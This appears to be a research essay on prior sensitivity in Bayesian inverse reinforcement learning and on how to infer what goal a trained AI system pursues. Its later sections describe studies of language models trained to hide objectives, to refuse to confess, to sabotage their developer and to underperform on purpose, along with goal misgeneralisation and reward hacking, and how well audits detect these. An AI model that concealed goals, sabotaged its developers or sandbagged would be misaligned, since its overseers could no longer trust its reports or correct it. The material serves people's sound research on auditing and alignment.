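The simplest method is to repeat the inference under a few named priors. For the two-room building after the wire swap, the three priors from the last section give a 20% (only buttons matter), 46% (independent normal) and 80% (only rooms matter) chance of heading for room B. Without the swap, all three give 80%. The recorded presses therefore determine the forecast for the original building, but the forecast for the rewired one still depends on the prior.

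Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021) explain in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* why prior sensitivity analysis is a better test of identification than comparing the prior with the posterior. Data can move the posterior of an unidentified parameter, as happened with strain A, but the answer will still depend on the prior.

A few priors can also agree by accident. An observer who tried normal priors with standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 10 would get a central forecast of 46% from all three, and only the width of the interval would change.

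### Strengthening and weakening the prior

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) describe a more automatic check in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*. They raise the prior to a power α close to 1 and measure how much the posterior changes. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. For example, a normal prior with standard deviation σ becomes one with standard deviation σ/√α. They then scale the likelihood in the same way, which is roughly like having more or fewer observations.

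The analyst doesn't have to fit the model again. Given a sample of parameter values θ from the original posterior, it is enough to reweight each one by

$$p(\theta)^{\alpha-1} \quad\text{or}\quad p(\text{data}\mid\theta)^{\alpha-1},$$

depending on whether the prior or the likelihood is being scaled. This would be a big saving in Bayesian IRL, where each new reward function may require a new policy.

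If the posterior responds to the likelihood but not to the prior, the data dominate. If it responds to both, the prior and the data may conflict. If it responds to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data contain little information about that parameter. Kallioinen and colleagues treat a score of 0.05 as a reasonable sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, that score corresponds roughly to the mean moving by 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

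One of their examples predicts body fat from 13 measurements, with the same normal prior on every coefficient. The coefficient for wrist size had a sensitivity score of 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. Wrists vary much less than abdomens, so a prior meant to be vague was informative for the wrist coefficient. After they rescaled the priors, the coefficient went from −1.45 to −1.86 and its prior sensitivity disappeared. They warn against repeatedly adjusting priors just to make the warnings stop.

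In the two-room building with a normal prior, power-scaling would correctly show that the data contain no information about *D*, the difference in value between the rooms. The observer already knows the policy exactly, so scaling the likelihood changes nothing. Doubling the power of the prior reduces the standard deviation of *D* by 29%, and halving it increases the standard deviation by 41%. If σ is 1, the 95% interval for the forecast is 12% to 85% with the power doubled and 2% to 97% with it halved. The centre stays at 46% because power-scaling changes the width of a normal prior but not its mean. The observer would learn that the forecast is uncertain, but not that an equally reasonable prior gives a forecast of 80%.

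Power-scaling has two other limitations that matter more for IRL. One is that it leaves a uniform prior unchanged, since a constant raised to any power is still a constant. An observer who gave each reward a uniform prior between −1 and 1 would find no prior sensitivity, even though those bounds largely determine the width of the interval.

It also can't give any weight to a reward that the prior rules out. Suppose one observer allows only rewards for rooms, another allows only rewards for buttons, and both have a moderate amount of data. Each posterior would be sensitive to the likelihood and hardly at all to the prior, which is the pattern analysts hope for. But one observer would forecast about 80% for the rewired building and the other about 20%.

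### Allowing every prior

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) avoid having to choose a few priors in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*. As before, they split the prior into a part that data can revise, *p*(φ), and a part that data can't, *p*(λ | φ). They keep a single prior for φ but allow every distribution for λ within the identified set, which produces a range of posteriors instead of one.

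This range is surprisingly easy to calculate. Let *C* be the set of values that make some claim true. The lowest posterior probability of the claim, over all the allowed priors, is the probability that the whole identified set lies inside *C*. The highest is the probability that at least part of it does:

$$\text{lowest} = P(\text{identified set} \subset C \mid \text{data}), \qquad \text{highest} = P(\text{identified set} \cap C \neq \emptyset \mid \text{data}).$$

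We get the lowest probability by choosing a prior that puts λ outside *C* whenever the identified set allows it, and the highest by choosing one that puts λ inside *C* whenever the set allows it.

Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 people test positive for the infection that has two strains. The probability that strain A infects less than 43% of the population is then at least 97%, whatever the agency believes about the split between strains. But the probability that strain A infects more than 10% can be anywhere from 0 to almost exactly 1, depending on that belief.

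Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, if the identified set has no gaps, the range of posterior means converges to it as data accumulate. Economists already apply a similar idea to their own version of IRL. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) derives a posterior for the identified set from the posterior for people's choice probabilities.

For the two-room agent, *D* is the unidentified part that matters. The table compares the forecasts for the original building, a fault that reverses the effect of 10% of presses, and the full swap.

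| Prior or set of priors | Usual button, original building | Usual button, 10% fault | Heads for B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only buttons matter | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Independent normal, central forecast | 80% | 78% | 46% |
| Only rooms matter | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Every prior with rewards between −1 and 1 | 80% | 74–81% | 12–86% |
| Every prior | 80% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

In the last row, the forecast for either altered building can be anything strictly between 0 and 1, while the forecast for the original building does not change. If the observer had seen only 100 presses, 80 of them towards B, the forecast for the original building would have an interval of about 71% to 87%. But this uncertainty comes from the small sample, and more presses would reduce it.

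The fourth row is more encouraging. If the observer assumes only that every reward is between −1 and 1, the behaviour supports a fairly precise forecast for the 10% fault, but it still provides little information about the full swap.

Giacomini and Kitagawa also suggest measuring how much of an interval's precision comes from the choice of a single prior. Their measure is 1 minus the ratio of the interval's width to the width of the interval that allows for every prior. For the full swap, it is 14% under the normal prior with σ = 1, 87% under the normal prior with σ = 0.1, and 100% under the restriction to rooms.

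### Between one prior and all of them

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) argue in *Estimation under Ambiguity* that a single prior and the set of all priors can both misrepresent what a researcher knows. An observer may have good reason to doubt that the agent gets a reward of 154 in one room, but no reason to choose one particular distribution for *D*.

One proposal is to use every prior within a set distance of a benchmark. With a normal prior and σ equal to 1, the benchmark distribution for *D* has a mean of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.74. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is limited to 0.5, the mean can move by one standard deviation either way. The forecasts at those two means are 19% and 77%. That range is more informative than 0 to 100%, but someone still has to choose the limit of 0.5.

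Another option is to reserve some probability for the unknown. Suppose that, knowing the policy, the observer is 90% sure that the agent cares only about rooms. The forecast of 74% at the end of the last section gave the remaining 10% to buttons. If the observer has no idea what else the agent might care about, the forecast becomes

$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times (\text{anything from } 0 \text{ to } 100\%) = 72\%\text{ to }82\%.$$

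This is a useful way to express partial knowledge, though its precision depends on whether the observer deserves to be 90% sure.

The range can also guide decisions. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) chooses the policy with the smallest expected loss under the worst prior in the full set. Under this rule, an operator who would lose money whenever the agent headed for room A would have to plan as if the agent will nearly always go there after the swap.

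This rule needs more care with a restricted set of priors. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* gives an example in which a decision maker believes that a policy's average effect is zero, so approving it has an expected loss of zero under every prior in the set. But if she considers the worst prior separately for each possible study result, the expected loss becomes positive, because she has combined priors that can't all be true. This problem doesn't arise with the full set of priors.

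### How the analysis can falsely reassure

A prior sensitivity analysis can miss an assumption that all the priors share. An observer could try dozens of priors on the value of each room and call the result robust because each gives 80% for the rewired building, even though none of them allows for rewards for buttons. Arora and Doshi note that the accuracy of IRL depends on choosing features that cover everything the agent cares about and distinguish between those things. If the agent values the battery charger in room B, comparing rewards for rooms with rewards for buttons will not reveal this.

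The observer may also check the wrong quantity, such as fit to the observed behaviour, which is perfect for every reward function in the identified set. Kallioinen and colleagues recommend checking the sensitivity of predictions in complex models, but this helps only if the predictions are for the environment the observer cares about. A prediction of more presses in the original building would pass every test in this section.

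An inaccurate approximation to the posterior can also hide sensitivity to the prior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two fast methods against a slower sampler on a grid of nine squares. For five of the squares, the method of Chan and van der Schaar gave the reward a standard deviation below 0.2, when it should have been between 40 and 64. Raising a tuning setting from 0.2 to 0.5 made almost all the standard deviations nearly zero, while reducing it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. Someone who varied only the prior might mistake this false precision for robustness.

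### Varying the behavioural model

All the forecasts so far assume that the agent is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. A sensitivity analysis should vary these assumptions too, because the observed behaviour can't confirm them. For any discount factor, some reward function fits the 80% policy exactly.

With the independent normal prior and a discount factor of γ, the same calculation as before gives the central log-odds of heading for B after the swap as

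$$-\ln 4 \times \frac{1-\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

The forecast is 30% if γ is 0.5, 46% if it is 0.9, and 50% if it is 0.99. The restrictions to rooms and to buttons still give 80% and 20%, so in this example the prior matters more than the discount factor.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the behavioural model is wrong. They define the distance between two rewards as 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

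An error in the temperature is harmless by this measure, but it can still affect a forecast for a new environment. If the temperature is really 2, the inferred rewards should be twice as large, so a prior with σ = 1 is effectively half as wide. The central forecast for the swap stays at 46%, but its 95% interval shrinks from 6–92% to 19–76%. Limits such as −1 and 1 also mean little unless the observer knows the temperature.

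Skalse and Abate prove that an error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, unless the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. In their example, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose we add 900 to the reward for going to the stop and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel. With a discount factor of 0.89, the detour becomes worth 10 more, which may be enough to change the agent's choice. An observer who gets the discount factor slightly wrong can therefore infer a reward that ranks policies very differently from the true one. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities, even in a single state.

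As before, these worst cases depend on large rewards that almost cancel each other out. With the normal prior in the two-room building, changing the assumed discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 moves the central forecast by less than half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate also mention 2021 experiments in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but these shrank as the models improved.

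### Small errors in the observed policy

A tiny error in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. Suppose an agent gets 0.01 for each press that leads to B in the original building and nothing for other presses. If it cares only about the buttons, it heads for B 50.25% of the time. If it gets the 0.01 for the other button in each room instead, it heads for B 49.75% of the time. These two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but it would take about 160,000 presses for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors.

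Skalse and Abate prove that we can't avoid this by requiring every reward function to have the same overall size, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared rewards. For example, we could give the agent 1.005 for each press that leads to B and 0.995 for each other press, or the reverse. Both reward functions have the same size, but nearly all of it comes from a constant that has no effect on behaviour. The part that does affect behaviour is as small as before.

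This is mainly a problem for agents that seem almost indifferent. If the observer recorded 79% instead of 80% for our two-room agent, and assumed that the rooms had equal value, the inferred advantage of the usual button would fall only from 1.39 to 1.32. The observer could exclude the troublesome cases by requiring a minimum size for the part of the reward that affects behaviour, but could justify this only if they already knew that the agent had clear preferences.

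An observer can also treat the behavioural model as unknown. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) points out that the observer can put priors on the discount factor and the transition probabilities. But this adds quantities that the behaviour may not identify. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018, in a result cited by Skalse and Abate, that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both the reward and the behavioural model from one set of data.

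### Has anyone done this for IRL?

Few published IRL studies seem to vary the prior over rewards to test whether a conclusion still holds. Ramachandran and Amir, and Choi and Kim, compared priors, but to find which gave the most accurate results when the true reward was known. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) assumes a uniform prior and leaves the effects of other priors to future work. This is a significant gap for a paper about performance guarantees, because a probability calculated from the posterior is only as reliable as the prior.

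Researchers who compare IRL algorithms vary the prior indirectly, since most non-Bayesian algorithms correspond to some choice of prior, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. But the algorithms also measure fit to behaviour differently, so a disagreement between two of them doesn't show whether the prior or the measure of fit caused it.

There is also no obvious neutral prior to use as a benchmark. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) constructs priors for one environment and proves that they can favour some behaviours over others in a new one, even when the two environments differ only in their discount factor.

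### Limits that come from measurement

Disease modellers can often use measurements to decide which priors are plausible. In the SIS example, given only the infected count, the reproduction number under the three-day cap could range from about 0.35, if the average infectious period was 20 days, to about 1.9, if it was two days.

Suppose a study follows 50 patients and finds an average of five days. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 3.6 to 6.4 days for the average, and 0.93 to 1.42 for the reproduction number with the cap. The health authority still can't tell whether the cap would end the disease. With 500 patients and the same average, the range for the reproduction number narrows to 1.06 to 1.21, so the cap would reduce the disease without ending it, whichever prior the modeller chose within that range.

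The limits of −1 and 1 for the two-room agent have no such basis. A sceptic could replace them with −10 and 10, and observing more presses in the original building could not rule out either pair, because both allow rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly.

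## Where could prior knowledge of an AI system's reward come from?

The developers of an AI system know much more about it than how it behaves. They wrote the training code, have the finished network, and can ask the system questions. This knowledge can support a prior, as a study of patients can, but only if it would probably have been different for a system with a different reward.

### The training record

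Suppose the developers trained the two-room agent in the original building, with a reward of 1 for every step that ended in room B. Their code defines the reward only by the room, but a reward of 1 for pressing Y in A or X in B would have produced the same number after every step, and so would have changed the agent in exactly the same way. The training log therefore can't show whether the agent came to value being in room B or making those presses.

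Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, reason in a similar way about the designer. Their method treats the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. It assumes that she tends to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\text{stated reward} \mid \text{intended reward}) \propto e^{\beta G}.$$

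*G* is the average intended reward a robot would earn in the training environment by following the stated reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing what reward to state. Two possible intended rewards that call for the same behaviour in training should then be about equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map has no lava, so she has no reason to get the reward for lava right. A robot that takes the stated reward literally may drive straight through lava on a new map. With inverse reward design, the robot treats many different rewards for lava as possible and plans for the worst of them. The robot reliably avoided lava in simple maps where it could recognise each kind of terrain, but did worse when a classifier labelled unfamiliar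 terrain as something familiar. The same caution would also make it avoid something unexpected but good, such as a pot of gold.

This is a sensible way to interpret instructions, but the robot learns nothing about lava from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that their inference is approximately the same as applying IRL to β imagined demonstrations in the training environment. It therefore has the same ambiguity as IRL, and the prior has to determine what the designer thinks of lava. The method also infers what the designer wants, whereas predicting a trained system requires knowing what the system learned to pursue.

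An agent can learn to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for, even when the designer makes no mistake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

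Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) rewarded a model for correct answers to multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned to favour that position, and its behaviour also shifted on questions unlike those in training. The reward was correct for every training question, although people often call this reward hacking. A model that always chose A would receive the same reward as one that worked out the right answer. More generally, according to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal if the training data fit two goals that differ substantially elsewhere.

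The training record is more informative if the goals sometimes required different behaviour during training. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But agents can still learn an imperfect proxy. In a maze game where the cheese was always somewhere near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area. In another game, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, but keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed the reward.

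### Learning from similar agents

Developers can get a better prior by studying other agents with similar training. Brown and Young try to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. They give each simulated agent a few numbers for how much it values features such as redness, and work out how each stage of training would change those numbers. They fitted this model to 298 agents and report that it predicts preferences well, even for kinds of training history it was not fitted to.

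Training history affected the agents' preferences in ways that could not be predicted from the final reward alone. Agents that had learned to seek one object and then another still valued features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new object's other feature. Reversing the order of training could significantly change an agent's preferences.

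This approach passes the test. Suppose the developers of the two-room agent train 50 copies from different random starting points, swap the wires, and find that 45 usually head for room B while five usually press their old buttons. They can then reasonably give the next copy a 90% chance of valuing rooms, with a standard error of about 4 points. The earlier forecast of 74% would then be based on measurement, much like an estimate of an infectious period from following 50 patients.

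However, a prior based on earlier agents is only reliable if the next agent comes from the same process. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more to their agents than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more. Both experiments used neural networks that navigated mazes from images, but someone who took a prior from one to the other would have been confidently wrong.

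The problem is probably worse for language models, which go through several very different stages of training and cost far too much to train 50 times. The last stage may also be an incomplete guide to the model's reward. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) inferred how much weight models gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. It compared all eight combinations of two base models, two sets of feedback data and two training methods. The base model seemed to affect the final balance more than the feedback data or the training method did, which a prior based only on the feedback data would have missed.

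### Auditing the finished system

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could discover a deliberately hidden goal. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) has since provided a copy for other researchers to test their methods on.

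Three of the four teams found the objective. This is encouraging, because a different objective would presumably have left different traces. But we can't judge how much to trust the next audit from only four teams and one model.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or becoming defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool, which generates many openings for the model to continue as plain text.

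An observer could turn the ten guesses into a prior, but should leave about 42% of the probability for something that isn't on the list. That figure depends on how the model was trained. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51% for models that learned from documents describing the behaviour and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22% for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model doesn't know which of these it resembles.

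Access to the network's internals has so far added little to what conversation reveals. On the easiest models, tools that read or alter the network's internal activity raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Sometimes the tools found relevant evidence but the investigator didn't understand it. For example, one tool picked up features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, and the investigator went on asking generic questions about coding.

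Human judgement can still make a large difference. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor flagged only one of the saboteurs. A human who had two hours to read the auditor's most worrying transcripts classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their intentions, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

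All these tests rely on researchers knowing what they put into the model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* raises the harder problem of checking whether an audit has missed something when nobody planted the model's goals.

### Asking the system

A system's own account of its goals could be very useful if it was accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character had a random weight for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height. The models saw examples of choices but never the weights. When asked for the weights, they gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they actually used. Models without this training couldn't guess the weights.

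Training the models to report the weights for some characters raised the correlation for the others to about 0.75. It also improved their reports about preferences that the experiment had not changed. If the relationship is roughly linear, a report with a correlation of 0.75 reduces the standard deviation of a prior by about a third, compared with only 16% for a correlation of 0.54. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting, since training a model to make choices might also train it to describe those choices.

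These reports pass the test for the weights, but behaviour had already identified the weights, which is how the experimenters could check the answers. If the two-room agent told us that it valued the room, we could not check this from its behaviour in the original building. We would have to assume that reports are as accurate about the unidentifiable parts of a reward as about the identifiable ones.

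Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then train a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own. The add-on should then make a new copy describe its behaviour without being told what it is. An investigator with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% as the next best result, but the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' paper reached 58%, so the improvement may be small.

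They also tested the add-on with the copy of Marks and colleagues' model. Across 100 answers, the model's self-reports included 16 of its 52 known behaviours, compared with two without the add-on. The model had learned one of the 16 without direct training. But none of the self-reports mentioned trying to get high scores from reward models, which was the purpose of all the other behaviours. The reports described the policy well enough to be useful, but left out the part of the reward that would predict behaviour in a new situation.

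Weak reports can still be evidence if we know how often they are wrong. With the add-on, 33% of answers from two models that deliberately underperformed contained a claim of this kind, compared with 16% of answers from similar models that didn't underperform. A developer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that a model was deliberately underperforming should raise that to about 19% after one such answer. Further answers from the same model would add less, because they would probably share the same errors.

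The method also describes changes to a model better than it describes the original model. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the task as describing the difference between an original model and a further-trained version. When Shenoy and colleagues put a behaviour into the original model instead, the model's reporting rate for that behaviour fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This is a significant limitation if the original model matters as much as Murthy and colleagues' results suggest.

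### Simplicity

An observer with no useful records or reports might prefer the simplest explanation. Preferring sparse rewards did not help with the two-room agent, even though the observer knew how the agent chose its actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers the case where the observer must also infer how the agent chooses its actions.

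They divide behaviour into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which plays the part of the behavioural model. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. For any reward function at all, some planner makes the pair fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. In probabilistic terms, the likelihood of a reward is

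$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

so the observer can't even calculate it without a prior on planners.

The table applies this to a two-room agent that always presses Y in A and X in B.

| Planner | Reward | What this says about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best course of action | 1 for ending in B | It values room B and is good at getting there |
| Takes the worst course of action | −1 for ending in B | It dislikes room B and always fails to avoid it |
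| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for its usual button, 0 for the other | It values doing exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for its usual button, 0 for the other | It dislikes everything it does |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | It values nothing |

The last three rows seem like cheating, and the natural way to exclude them would be a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, which they write as *K*. Given a program for any pair that fits, one more short instruction (apply the planner to the reward) produces the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the last three rows. Therefore

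$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{any pair that fits}) + c,$$

where *c* is small in any reasonable programming language. The degenerate pairs are always among the simplest.

The second row is only slightly more complicated than the first, because it adds just two minus signs. The minus signs cancel in every possible environment, so no experiment on the agent's behaviour could distinguish the two rows.

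Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They call this informal part of their argument a conjecture. It depends on human psychology more than the other parts do, so it may not hold for a simple artificial agent.

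Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If we also count running time, the planner that ignores its reward still scores well, because it runs about as fast as the policy. If we require the planner and reward to be about equally complicated, we exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of these pairs in some states and another in the rest.

### How much does knowing the algorithm help?

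Developers of an artificial system know its training algorithm, which partly solves the problem of guessing its planner. Training made the agent more likely to repeat actions that earned reward, so there is little reason to describe it as disliking room B and repeatedly failing to avoid it, rather than as liking room B. The choice between these descriptions doesn't matter to someone who only wants to forecast the agent's behaviour. It matters more to someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants, which was Armstrong and Mindermann's concern about people.

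But if we treat the training algorithm as the planner, the reward we recover is the training reward. The CoinRun agent then wants the coin and is bad at getting it whenever the coin isn't at the end. We could equally say it wants to go right and is good at it. The algorithm gives us no reason to prefer the first description, because a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end would have produced exactly the same training.

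Developers can also look at the algorithm that the finished agent runs. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. She calls in both cases, but her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second.

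This does pass the test, because different goals come with different programs. However, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it works only if variables with names like "cards" mean what they seem to mean. A neural network's variables don't even have names, and AuditBench suggests that they are still hard to interpret.

Another option is to assume a little about the planner and learn the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this promising, and note that people must do something similar, since they often agree about what other people want. Skalse and Abate mention a 2019 attempt to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, which ran into significant practical difficulties. Assuming, for example, that an agent is nearly optimal can be reasonable if it performs well in training, but this excludes only bad planners and doesn't help decide between rooms and buttons.

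### Does a trained model have a reward function?

Doctors can time an infectious period because it exists whether or not anyone has modelled the epidemic. It is less clear that a trained AI system contains anything that corresponds to its reward function.

Some systems contain something close to a readable reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans its route using an explicit number for each kind of terrain, and anyone with access to the program could read those numbers. The CoinRun agents had a component, the critic, that learned to estimate future reward. But Langosco and colleagues found that the critic and the part that chose the actions had learned different proxies. The critic assigned high value to a location, while the agent acted as if it valued moving right, so a developer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have been wrong.

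People who think that trained models have reward functions can instead point to how well a few numbers predict behaviour. Some reward function always fits, so a fit alone isn't enough. But Brown and Young's training didn't require their agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, and one score per object still predicted most of those preferences. Murthy and colleagues found something similar in language models that had to comment on, say, a friend's bad cake. The small set of values they inferred predicted held-out answers with about half the error of randomly chosen values.

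Langosco and colleagues define an agent as goal-directed if its behaviour is more probable under a mixture of possible rewards than under a mixture of mechanical policies with no goal. This definition is reasonable, but both mixtures need priors. An observer would therefore need a prior to decide whether the agent has a reward at all, before using one to infer what that reward is.

The main counterevidence is that a language model's apparent goals change with its instructions. Murthy and colleagues shifted a model's balance between honesty and kindness by telling it which to prioritise, and the shift was larger than in people given similar instructions. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs mostly behaved normally on tasks unrelated to Anthropic. Each of Plunkett and colleagues' models held 100 sets of preferences and used the one the prompt called for.

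We can still describe such a model with one reward function by including the prompt in the state, just as a person can consistently want an umbrella only when it rains. But that function is much less useful for prediction. For Plunkett and colleagues' models, it needs 500 weights, five for each character. Since the experimenters chose those weights at random, we can't use a model's choices of condos for Macbeth to predict its choices of refrigerators for Thor.

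## What have attempts to infer the rewards of language models found?

Researchers have inferred rewards that predict fairly well which of two texts a trained language model wrote, and new models trained on those rewards behave much like the original. But several rewards can predict this equally well. None of the studies discussed here tested how much its conclusions depended on the prior.

In most attempts, researchers train a language model on a reward they already know, often the scores from a toxicity classifier. They then try to recover that reward from the model's text alone, and can check their result against the known reward.

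### What a pair of responses reveals

These studies usually treat a whole response as one action. The prompt is the state, and nothing follows the response, so potential shaping can't move reward from one step to another. Developers also usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its original version during training. If β is the weight on this penalty and training reaches its optimum, the trained model gives response *o* to prompt *x* with probability

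$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(o\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(o\mid x)\, e^{R(o)/\beta}.$$

Suppose an observer sees two responses to the same prompt, *a* and *b*, one from each model. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that *a* came from the trained model is

$$\frac{e^{R(a)/\beta}}{e^{R(a)/\beta}+e^{R(b)/\beta}}.$$

The original model's probabilities cancel out, so an observer can recover the reward by learning to tell the trained model's responses from the original's. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) derives a version that uses one response from the trained model and several from the original.

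A reward inferred in this way explains only what training changed. If the base model already flattered its users and training did not change this, flattery gets no inferred reward, even though the trained model still flatters users. This is a serious omission if the base model shapes the trained model's values more than the feedback does, as Murthy and colleagues found.

The pairs also can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. Suppose the original model's toxic responses all contain both insults and swear words, and the trained model's responses contain neither. The reward might penalise the insults, the swearing or both. The difference matters for predicting how the model will treat a polite insult or a friendly message full of swear words.

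### Recovering a known reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a toxicity reward from two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They looked for a linear reward that scored the trained models' non-toxic responses above the original models' toxic ones. They report that the inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy. The figures in their appendix put the accuracy for the smaller model lower, at about 75%, because its reward recognised 99.2% of the non-toxic sentences but only half of the toxic ones in a test set with equal numbers of each.

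They then trained new copies of the models on the inferred rewards. On one benchmark, the smaller model's rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. The larger model's rate fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the true reward. This second match is weak evidence, because the true reward barely lowered the rate either.

Joselowitz and colleagues also compared the 60 rewards they obtained from 60 epochs of fitting. Eight of them classified text about equally well but gave it quite different scores. Some gave high scores to non-toxic text, while others gave very negative scores to toxic text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because it might reflect a range of human preferences. However, a reward of 10 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text leads to the same choices as 0 and −10, so some of the variety may have no effect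 on behaviour. Eight rewards from one fitting process are also not a representative sample of the rewards that fit.

In a larger test, Beigi and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on five different reward models and tried to recover each one. The rank correlation between the inferred and true scores was between 0.81 and 0.89, and both sets of scores ranked pairs of responses in the same order 84–88% of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained on the inferred rewards won 46–49% of comparisons with models trained on the true rewards, where 50% would mean no preference.

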